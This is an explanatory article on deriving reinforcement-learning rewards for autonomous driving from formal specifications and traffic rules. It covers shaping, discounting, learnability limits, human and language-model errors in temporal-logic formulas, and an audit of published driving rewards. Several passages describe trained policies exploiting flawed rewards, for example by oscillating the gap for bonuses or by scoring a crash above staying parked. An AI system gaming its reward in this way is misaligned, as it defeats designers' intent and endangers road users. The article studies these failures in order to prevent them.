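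No finite penalty is large enough for every difference d, which is also why Penlington and colleagues found no single weight that ranks every pair of plans correctly. If there are finitely many states and actions, the designer only has to compare finitely many deterministic policies, so d has a smallest value, and a penalty large enough for that value works for all of them. But the smallest d depends on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know.

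Enormous penalties are also hard to learn from. If a policy breaks the rule once in a million drives, a training run of 100,000 drives has about a 90% chance of containing no violation. If it does contain one, a penalty of 600 million lowers the average return per drive by 6,000, ten times the most the car can earn for progress.

### Extra reward that cancels out

Designers often add reward shaping to speed up learning, and one form of it is provably harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the car moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

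$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over a drive of T steps, every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum collapses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the drive never ends, discounting shrinks the first term to zero, provided the potentials are bounded. If the drive ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term is the same for every policy starting from that state, so all their expected returns shift by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

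A bonus of 1 for every metre the gap grows, with no penalty when it shrinks, would let a car earn 8 on every cycle by drifting back and forth between 12 and 20 metres indefinitely. If the gap were instead used as a potential, with no discounting, the car would gain 8 and then lose 8. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended this work to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

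The running-minimum reward for STL relies on the same cancellation, which fails under discounting. A drive with gaps of 12, 9 and 11 metres gets rewards of 2, −3 and 0, which add up to −0.7 with γ = 0.9. A drive with gaps of 12, 12 and 9 metres gets 2, 0 and −3, which add up to −0.43. Both drives have a robustness of −1, but the one with the later violation gets the higher return. If the designer instead gives the robustness as a reward at the end and uses the running minimum as a potential in the formula above, the two drives get equal returns.

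Potential-based shaping does affect training. Many algorithms store Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial Q-values come from the potential. The potential is in effect a first guess at these values, so a poor one can slow learning. Shaping also leaves the optimal policy for the designer's original reward unchanged, so if that reward was the average gap, the optimal policy still maximises the average gap.

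### Discounting and late violations

Discounting causes a deeper problem, because the reward can score a policy that always breaks a rule above one that rarely does. Suppose the car loses 1 when it first breaks the gap rule, with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second. One policy breaks the rule immediately in 5% of drives and never in the rest, so its expected loss is 0.05. Another breaks the rule in every drive, but only after 30 seconds, so its loss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which is slightly lower.

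Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this case, because the second policy now loses 0.74. But if its violation comes after five minutes, the loss is again just under 0.05.

Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of rewards avoids this. For the goal of eventually reaching a certain state, they construct a small set of states and actions where, for any discounted reward, some transition probabilities make the wrong policy optimal. The first few steps almost entirely determine a discounted return, so a policy that is certain to succeed very late earns almost the same return as one that never succeeds, and a quick policy that sometimes fails can earn more. The result covers reward machines and any other reward that depends on the history of the drive. Alur and colleagues say the proof is easy to modify for rules that must always hold.

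Long-run averages do work for both types of rule. For an "always" rule, a reward machine gives 1 at every step until the car breaks the rule and 0 from then on. Over an endless drive, the average is 1 if the car never breaks the rule and 0 if it ever does, so the expected average equals the probability of compliance. If all drives have a fixed length, a single undiscounted reward at the end, 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation, also has an expected value equal to that probability.

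### Rewards that count how often instead of whether

Some rules require an event to keep recurring, such as "always return to the right-hand lane eventually". Engineers can write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has "always", "eventually" and "until" but can't measure durations. A common method translates the formula into an automaton that tracks the drive, and rewards the car each time the automaton makes an accepting transition, one that a compliant drive keeps making.

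*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows that this recipe can select the wrong policy. In its counterexample, a program moving on a small grid must never enter a blue cell and must keep visiting green ones. One opening action guarantees success, while the other succeeds with probability p. When p is above one half, the policy with the highest average reward chooses the second action.

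The reward counts how often accepting transitions occur, but the rule requires only that they never stop. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps with one that makes them at every step in half of its runs and fails completely in the other half. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so the unreliable policy scores higher.

Their other counterexample involves a choice between two acceptable outcomes, as when a car must park for good in either of two lay-bys without entering a forbidden area on the way. A method Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014 builds a separate reward for each outcome. A car trained to reach one lay-by would leave the other if it arrived there, and risk entering the forbidden area again. With even odds on each move, the optimal policy under either reward succeeds only two thirds of the time, while a policy that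 stops at whichever lay-by it reaches first always succeeds.

Hahn and colleagues fix the reward by making each accepting transition end the run with a small probability, 1 − ζ. The program gets its reward only if the run ends this way. A policy that keeps making accepting transitions eventually gets the reward with probability 1, so their frequency no longer matters. Hahn and colleagues also use a type of automaton that doesn't require the designer to commit to one outcome in advance.

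They prove that once ζ is close enough to 1, every policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. How close ζ must be depends on the difference between the best and second-best policies, much as the penalty weight depended on d. Alur and colleagues regard this as the main drawback, because choosing ζ correctly requires knowing the transition probabilities, and in practice people pick a large default.

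### What finite data can guarantee

Even when the translation is perfect, how much data training needs is a separate question. For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms have a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user chooses a margin of error and a confidence level, and the algorithm finds, with that confidence, a policy within that margin of the best one. The number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

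*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if a known, finite number of steps is enough to decide whether a drive satisfies it. "Always" and "eventually" without a time limit don't meet this condition. Alur and colleagues independently proved that the guarantee is impossible for "always" rules without a time limit.

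The argument uses two environments that look the same. Imagine two roads and two gap settings. On one road, the short setting carries a tiny probability p at each step of a violation, and the long setting carries none. On the other road it is the reverse. If the drive never ends, the wrong setting breaks the rule with certainty and the right one never does. Until a violation occurs in training, the algorithm can't tell which road it is on and can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that to be right with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least

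$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For 90% confidence this is about 1,600 samples when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as one likes, no fixed number of samples is enough for every road.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on an example of this kind. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply.

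The same pair of roads shows a problem with relying on simulators. A policy that is perfect in one environment can have no chance of satisfying the rule in another whose transition probabilities differ by an arbitrarily small amount. But this result requires the drive to last forever. If the probabilities differ by one in a billion per step, a one-hour drive with ten steps a second would break the rule only about 0.004% of the time.

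### Ways around the impossibility results

For driving, the most convincing reply is to put a time limit in the rule, because every drive ends. Yang and colleagues prove that this makes a PAC guarantee possible. At ten steps per second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps, so events with probability p per step can cause a violation in at most a fraction 36,000 × p of drives. An algorithm can therefore ignore events rarer than one in 3.6 million steps and still get within 1% of the best policy.

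Getting within one drive in a million, however, requires a threshold of one in 36 billion steps. The guarantee exists, but achieving the precision required for road safety could take an impractical amount of data.

Another reply is to assume some knowledge of the environment. Jothimurugan (2023), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, notes that existing guarantees for logical specifications rely on extra information, such as the smallest non-zero transition probability. A simulator's developer may be able to supply that number, but nobody can for a public road. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) covers LTL and the broader class of omega-regular rules. Yang and colleagues' theorem still applies, so any such guarantee for rules without a time limit must depend on some further property of the environment.

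Another option is to weaken the logic. In a discounted logic, later events count for less, so the first part of a drive nearly determines its value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a more general condition for learnability, roughly that a long enough initial stretch determines the value to any desired accuracy. However, the guarantee then applies to a different rule. Under a discounted "always", tailgating after an hour hardly matters, whereas a traffic law applies equally throughout the drive.

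*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses long-run averages for tasks that never end. This avoids the bias towards early events, but Alur and colleagues show that long-run averages are as sensitive to tiny modelling errors as the rules are.

Bozkurt and colleagues proved in 2026 that a return of 1 guarantees compliance with an STL rule, but their theorem does not cover lower returns. They describe the expected return as, in general, a lower bound on the probability of compliance for automata that involve choices. That bound is doubtful for their own machine, which splits its probability evenly whenever a rule starts a new timed obligation. A car that misses one such obligation in every drive could keep about half its return without ever satisfying the rule.

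### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

So far the specification has been a rule about single drives. A designer might instead specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of drives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that each of these three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov (memoryless) reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes one of that paper's examples, with two states and two actions, in which the only acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states.

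Suppose a car must pass two traffic islands on the same side, either left or right. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses a similar task, "always go in the same direction", and explains why a Markov reward cannot express it. A Markov reward determines a set of best actions in each state, and any policy that picks from those sets is optimal. If left-left and right-right are both optimal, then left and right are both best actions at each island, so left-right is optimal too.

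Adding memory to the state solves this problem. If the state records which side the car chose at the first island, a reward can penalise switching sides. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reports that a simple way of adding state resolves one of the counterexamples. Reward machines already add this kind of memory, so for driving the result is mainly a reason to check that the state contains everything the rule refers to. Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that build a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists.

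Another option is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that a reward with several components can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. This gives some theoretical support to designs that score rule violations separately.

### Optimal policies and trained networks

Nearly all of these theorems describe the policy with the highest possible return. A trained neural network rarely achieves that return, and the guarantees may not hold for one that only comes close. Alur and colleagues prove that no step-by-step translation of "always" rules into discounted rewards can ensure in general that a policy with a nearly maximal return also has a nearly maximal probability of compliance. Potential-based shaping is an exception among the positive results because it shifts every policy's return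 by the same amount. A policy that falls 3 short of the best return with shaping therefore also falls 3 short without it.

An experiment by Hahn and colleagues shows that training can fail to find the policy that is optimal in theory. One of their models allows only two policies. The first makes many accepting transitions early on but eventually violates the specification, while the second makes none at first but eventually satisfies it. In theory, the second policy has the higher value for any ζ between 0 and 1. But after 20,000 training episodes with a low ζ, the algorithm assigned both policies the same value and mixed them, so it satisfied the specification only half the time. It learned the correct policy only when ζ was closer to 1.

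A large penalty does provide one guarantee that doesn't depend on optimality. In the earlier example progress is worth at most 600, so a policy with expected return J breaks the rule with probability at most

$$q \le \frac{600 - J}{W}$$

With W = 60,000 and J = 540, the policy breaks the rule on at most one drive in a thousand, however the engineers trained it. But J is the true expected return, and engineers have only an estimate from test drives. A policy that breaks the rule once in 10,000 drives has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test drives without a violation, and its average return over those drives would then be too high by about 6. If it earned the full 600 on every test drive, the formula would give a violation probability of zero.

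## Evidence on whether the specification is right

Every theorem about translating a specification into a reward takes the specification as given, so a faithful reward reproduces any error in it. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) cites software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than coding mistakes.

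### Mistakes in writing formulas

Even people with training in temporal logic often write formulas that don't mean what they intended. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested 57 students on an applied logic course, 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic (LTL) before, and, a year later, 11 more students. When translating short English sentences into LTL, both groups of students got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. All three groups made fewer errors translating formulas into English, with the students getting 23% and 24% wrong and the researchers 15%.

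Some of the wrong answers came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that a blue light is on now or later, or that it must switch from off to on, and 18 of the first group's answers were correct under a reading the researchers hadn't intended.

The most common error was leaving out "always". Take the rule that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down:

$$G\,(\text{pedestrian} \Rightarrow \text{slow})$$

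Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment of the drive. Any drive that starts on an empty road then satisfies it, so a car that never slows down for anyone would still receive the reward of 1 for compliance on such a drive.

Students also had trouble with "until" in LTL. "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but half of the first group and 9 of the 11 later students showed signs of missing this. Mehdipour and colleagues give a driving formula with "until" that requires a car to slow down for a pedestrian on the road until she reaches the sidewalk. If she stops to talk to someone and is still in the road when the drive ends, the drive violates the formula, even if the car behaved perfectly.

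Timed formulas offer more ways to go wrong. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise requirements. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A user with a background in formal logic wrote

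$$F_{[0,30]}\big((v > 100) \Rightarrow G_{[0,20]}(v > 100)\big)$$

where F means "eventually". Every possible drive satisfies this formula. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, which makes the implication true. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, then it is above 100 for the first 20, so the implication is true at the start.

Used as a reward, this formula would favor the wrong behavior. The robustness of "if A then B" is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's robustness. A car that stands still for the whole drive therefore scores +100, while a car at a steady 150 scores only +50, even though only the second car did what the requirement asked.

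### Errors that software can find

Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that catches mistakes like this before anyone tests the system. It flags formulas that every drive satisfies or that no drive can satisfy. It also flags conditions that the rest of the formula implies, and parts that make no difference to whether the formula is satisfied. Before running these checks, the tool splits overlapping conditions into separate ranges. Otherwise it would treat "speed above 100" and "speed above 80" as unrelated symbols and miss any error that depends on the first implying the second.

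Even a sensible formula can be satisfied only because the situation it covers never arises. For example, every drive without pedestrians satisfies the rule about slowing down for them. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction, and a second algorithm from Dokhanchi and colleagues checks test drives for it. If the reward is based on such a rule, a car could earn full reward on empty roads without ever having to slow down for a pedestrian.

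Rules can also be reasonable individually but impossible to obey together. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes writing each traffic rule as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, and running the automata in parallel to find conflicts. This could expose a conflict like Singapore's between the one-metre gap and the solid double line, but only if the model includes a badly parked car on a narrow road.

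These checks concern logic, and a bad rule can pass them. The 10-metre gap rule is consistent and non-trivial and has no redundant parts, but it still lets a car tailgate at motorway speed. Software that checks the written rules also cannot detect a missing one, and incidents on public roads have revealed omissions of this kind.

### How well people judge a specification

Someone therefore has to read the rules and decide whether they capture what people want. A common argument for formal specifications is that humans can read them, unlike the numbers inside a neural network. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers that made this claim for temporal logic and found that none had tested it on people other than the authors. They then ran their own experiment.

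The experiment used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case had a starting position and an STL specification restricting how blue could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan allowed by the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some plans it allowed would lose.

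Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the mistakes. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better (the correlation with score was 0.28). But the 13 participants who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. This is a problem for any team that relies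 on its expert's confidence to decide which formulas to recheck.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. But one good plan doesn't show that a specification is valid, because the specification may also allow bad plans. An engineer can easily make the same mistake with a driving rule by reading "keep at least 10 metres", picturing a sensible car obeying it, and approving the rule. Training, however, looks for whichever behaviour earns the most reward among all those the rule allows, and that may not be the behaviour the engineer pictured.

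Hurley and colleagues tried to fix this in a follow-up study with 55 participants and a similar grid game. One of the three groups answered without drawing any paths. The other two first had to draw example paths that obeyed the specification. They needed three winning paths to call a specification valid, or one losing path to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software also checked that each path obeyed the specification.

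| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the extra time improved accuracy little, if at all. The overall accuracy of 65% isn't directly comparable with the 45% in the first study. The follow-up had two possible answers instead of three, so guessing would have scored 50%, and Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had evidently given up.

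The paths show that participants could understand a specification well enough to obey it and still miss its loophole. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to obey. But when the specification was invalid, wrong responses were more likely than right ones to come with paths that obeyed it. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and asking whether the rules would stop it.

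Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could help people check a formula by showing them behaviour that only just satisfies it. For the gap rule, it might show a car driving 10.1 metres behind another at 112 km/h. Many people who would approve the formula after reading it would probably reject it after seeing that drive.

These percentages are not error rates for engineers who work on autonomous vehicles. Most participants in the first study had little or no background in formal methods, and all were new to the task. They worked alone, without a simulator, and half the specifications they were given were wrong. Engineers usually know their system, can run tests, and lose more than a small bonus if they approve a bad rule. Siu and colleagues decline to link their results to real-world performance.

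The grid game was much easier than driving. The opponents stood still, winning had an exact definition, and the formulas in the first study contained only 17 to 49 symbols. A traffic code is far longer and has no agreed equivalent of winning. The bias towards acceptance also appeared in earlier experiments with another specification language, Z, and Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data. An expert's approval of a formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right, especially if the expert only read it.

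### Putting traffic law into logic

For traffic rules, engineers at least start from a text with legal authority. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German rules for dual carriageways into LTL. According to Mehdipour and colleagues, the formulas in that paper all have the form "always, if the premise is true, the conclusion is true". Maierhofer and colleagues (2020) formalized rules for German interstate roads in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. They drew on the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (an international treaty) and court decisions.

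Esterle and colleagues describe traffic rules as fuzzy and not well defined. Turning such a rule into a formula usually means choosing a threshold for a vague word. In their work, "accelerates" means that the acceleration exceeds a limit. Suppose a rule forbids a driver to accelerate while being overtaken. With a limit of zero, a car would break the rule whenever its speed fluctuated slightly, while a limit of 1 m/s² would let it gain 36 km/h in ten seconds. Both formulas match the rule's wording, so somebody has to work out which one matches its purpose. Court decisions help because they show how judges applied a vague word to actual events, but a ruling on one case rarely provides a threshold for all the others.

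Exceptions are harder still. If the 10-metre gap shouldn't apply just after another car has cut in, a first attempt might be

$$G\,\big(\neg O_{[0,3]}\,\text{cut-in} \Rightarrow d \ge 10\big)$$

which says that unless a car cut in during the last three seconds, the gap is at least 10 metres. This removes the unfair violation, but it also removes every restriction on the gap for three seconds. The car could even close in on the vehicle that cut in. In dense traffic, a new cut-in every few seconds would suspend the rule more or less permanently. The exception therefore needs a rule of its own, such as the duty in Regulation 157 to restore the distance at the next opportunity. That rule then needs definitions of "opportunity" and "harsh braking".

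One way to test the formulas is to run them on recorded traffic, as Esterle and colleagues did with a public dataset. This test is good at finding large errors. If nearly every driver on an ordinary motorway is breaking the law by a formula's standard, the formula is probably wrong.

Less extreme results are harder to interpret. If the formula for following distance flags 30% of drivers, the threshold may be too strict, or 30% of drivers may really follow too closely. To find out which, someone who knows the law has to watch a sample of the flagged drives. They also have to watch a sample of the unflagged drives, because a formula that is too lenient misses violations. A violation rate can also be low because the rule rarely applied. If a rule about being overtaken has no violations in 1,000 drives, but overtaking occurred in only six of them, only those six drives tested the rule.

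Recorded traffic is also a questionable standard for judging a legal rule. If most drivers exceed the speed limit, a formula that matches their behaviour misstates the law. It might still better describe how other road users expect a car to drive, so engineers have to decide whether they are trying to specify the law or those expectations.

### Which rule should give way

When rules conflict, the specification also has to rank them, and the ranking can be wrong even if every rule is right. Mehdipour and colleagues give an example of a ranking that few people would object to: keeping clear of pedestrians comes before staying in lane, which comes before obeying the speed limit. But they also report that there is no consensus on how, or to what extent, autonomous vehicles should follow such specifications, and that only a few studies deal formally with competing objectives.

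Some researchers try to get the ranking of rules from data. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a system that expresses road rules in STL and estimates how important each rule is while learning to predict what nearby vehicles will do. But these estimates reflect the priorities that drivers act on. A driver who speeds to keep up with traffic adds evidence that the speed limit is unimportant, even if the same driver would be annoyed to see an autonomous vehicle speed.

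Asking people to compare two drives through the same scene tests a ranking more directly. In one drive, the car might cross a solid line by half a metre to give a cyclist plenty of room, and in the other it stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. If most people prefer the first drive but the rulebook ranks the second higher, the rulebook's order should be reviewed. The order may still be right, because people watching a short clip may not know the law or notice an oncoming car. Their preference also doesn't make it legal to cross the line.

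### Formulas drafted by language models

Writing these formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using large language models. Some systems, such as TR2MTL (2024), draft metric temporal logic formulas from traffic laws. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the more general problem of translating English requirements into STL, and its examples show what kinds of errors to expect.

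Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 3-8B, a fairly small language model, on pairs of English sentences and formulas. In one test sentence, a signal "remains" below 0.3 from one to three time units later. The model wrote "eventually" instead of "always", so a single moment below 0.3 would satisfy the formula. Another sentence required the rear brake signal to come on within two seconds if the rear radar detects an obstacle and the car is in reverse gear. The model left out the reverse gear condition, so a car trained to obey the formula would brake on the motorway whenever its radar detected a vehicle behind it.

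In a third example, a temperature had to rise above 30°C at some time between two and four hours. The model added a clause requiring it to stay above 30°C for the whole period. Fang and colleagues classify this as redundancy, but the extra clause also makes the requirement much stricter.

To reduce such errors, Fang and colleagues trained the model further with four scores. These measure whether the formula mentions the right conditions, whether it resembles the original sentence when translated back into English, whether its length is about right, and how much its text overlaps with a reference formula. They report that the retrained model clearly outperformed earlier methods on two datasets, in both automatic and human evaluation. However, text overlap is a poor measure of a formula's meaning, because replacing G with F changes one letter and can turn a strict rule into one that almost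 any drive satisfies.

A different safeguard is to have a program check the draft. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft STL specifications of dangerous test scenarios, such as a car cutting in at a short gap. Each clause must state which vehicle it may change and which vehicles it may take into account. A type checker rejects drafts that break these constraints and returns the errors for the model to fix. From written descriptions, the system produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 pre-crash types that the public data could express.

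That result covers the whole process of generating scenarios, so it isn't an accuracy rate for the formulas, let alone for formulas of traffic law. The measure is also lenient, because it requires only one success per type, while a drafted traffic rule has to be right in every situation it covers. The type checker also wouldn't catch a draft that required a gap of 1 metre instead of 10.

People struggle to judge formulas, so asking them about individual drives may work better. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which a human teacher only labels example sequences as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language. To find out whether the teacher means "the gap is always at least 10 metres" or "the gap is at least 10 metres at some point", the software can show a drive with gaps of 12, 9 and 11 metres. This drive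 breaks the first rule and satisfies the second, so the teacher's label shows which rule they mean. The method has not yet been studied with human users, so its main assumption, that people label drives reliably, is untested. It can also only choose among its candidate formulas.

### The numbers inside the rule

A specification can have the right logical structure and a sound mathematical derivation but still be unsafe because of its numerical values. One example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework that Mobileye developed. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) describes RSS as a set of mathematical models that mimic subjective human decisions about safe driving. Mehdipour and colleagues call RSS influential and report that researchers have expressed its assumptions in STL.

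Its rule for following another car comes from a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating for a short response time and then brakes with at least some guaranteed strength. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time. By elementary mechanics, the required gap is

$$d_{min} = v_r t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2 + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

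or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a the acceleration during the response, b the rear car's braking and B the front car's.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and is then going at 21 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be 10.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 metres. Small changes to the assumptions move this a long way:

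| Response time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 29 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 44 m |
| 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 21 m |

The largest gap is more than twice the smallest, although every row uses the same formula. The Highway Code's two-second rule gives 40 metres at this speed, which matches the second row.

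The derivation guarantees that the rear car stops in time if the assumptions hold. Suppose engineers set the rear car's braking to 5 m/s², but on a wet road it can manage only 4 m/s². If the car keeps exactly the 29 metres the rule requires, it meets its specification, but in the worst case it still hits the stationary car ahead at about 34 km/h. Checking the formula would not prevent this, because the error is in the braking value, which has to come from brake tests on wet roads with worn tyres.

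## Checking a reward function before training

A reward function can be wrong even when the specification it was derived from is right. The programmer may have coded the wrong condition, or added a progress bonus that outweighs the penalty for breaking a rule. Many of these faults can be found before training, because a reward function is usually short enough that anyone can calculate the total reward, or return, for a given drive by hand. Checking early also makes faults easier to trace. If a trained car drives badly, the cause could be the reward or the training, but training doesn't affect a return calculated by hand.

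### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for reward functions, most of which need little more than pencil and paper. They treat failure on some checks as proof that the reward function is flawed, and failure on others as a warning.

| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Failing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no argument that they are harmless | A flaw |
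| Preference order | Two drives that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | A flaw |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would reject, but at which driving still scores above staying parked | A flaw |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that increases its return | A flaw |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that no term measures | A warning |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | A warning |
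| Trial and error | Weights that someone adjusted until the trained car drove well | A warning |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or condition for ending a drive | A warning |

The preference check can catch a flawed term that looks harmless. Suppose a reward measures progress as the fraction of the route covered. One policy always stops exactly halfway, and another completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

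The loophole check starts from a trained policy, so it can't find a loophole before the first training run. But a reviewer can do the same calculation without training. The reviewer takes a drive with some bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computes both returns. If the bad drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. A specification makes this easier because it determines which drive broke the rule.

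### What the audit found

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, mostly at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of these in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and end conditions, so Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the authors.

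Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, avoid changing lanes or keep the steering wheel straight. Each of these habits is usually good but sometimes bad. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten studied in detail, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

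Whether a term counts as shaping can depend on the law. One published reward function rewarded the car for driving in the right-hand lane when it was free. Some US states require this and others don't, so Knox and colleagues could not classify the term without knowing where the car was. A specification-derived reward has an advantage here, because a reviewer can look for the clause behind each term. There may be a clause for "keep right unless overtaking", but there is almost certainly none for "keep the steering wheel straight".

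For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could calculate the returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. One example is the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017. According to Knox and colleagues, it gives the car 1 for every metre of progress and deducts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway earns about 500, while staying parked earns 0. Another reward, from 2019, gives up to 5 every tenth of a second for speed and deducts 10 for a collision, so two tenths of a second at the maximum speed reward offsets a crash.

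All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues object that this can fit the reward to one algorithm, one set of test roads and one length of training run. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the designers tuned the reward to suit one of them. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer is tuning separate shaping terms, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

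The audit is several years old, so its percentages can't be assumed to describe current rewards, but some of the habits persist. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, still lists heading alignment among the commonly used reward terms. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks reward shaping alongside network design and training data as a factor in performance. That is reasonable if the researchers measure performance separately from the shaped reward.

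### How many kilometres per crash

A reward that ranks a certain crash below staying parked can still be far too tolerant of risk. To measure how tolerant it is, Knox and colleagues look for the probability p of completing a trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{park} = p\,G_{success} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}$$

Suppose a completed trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and a drive that crashes halfway has a return of −900. Then 100p = 900(1 − p), so p = 0.9. At this indifference point the car completes nine trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long, and the crash happens halfway through another trip, the distance per collision is

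$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times 10 = 9.5 \times 10 = 95 \text{ km}$$

Under this reward function, any policy that drives more than 95 km per collision scores higher than staying parked, even though the penalty of 900 looks severe next to the reward of 100. At 95 km per collision, a commuter driving 20 km a day would crash about once a week.

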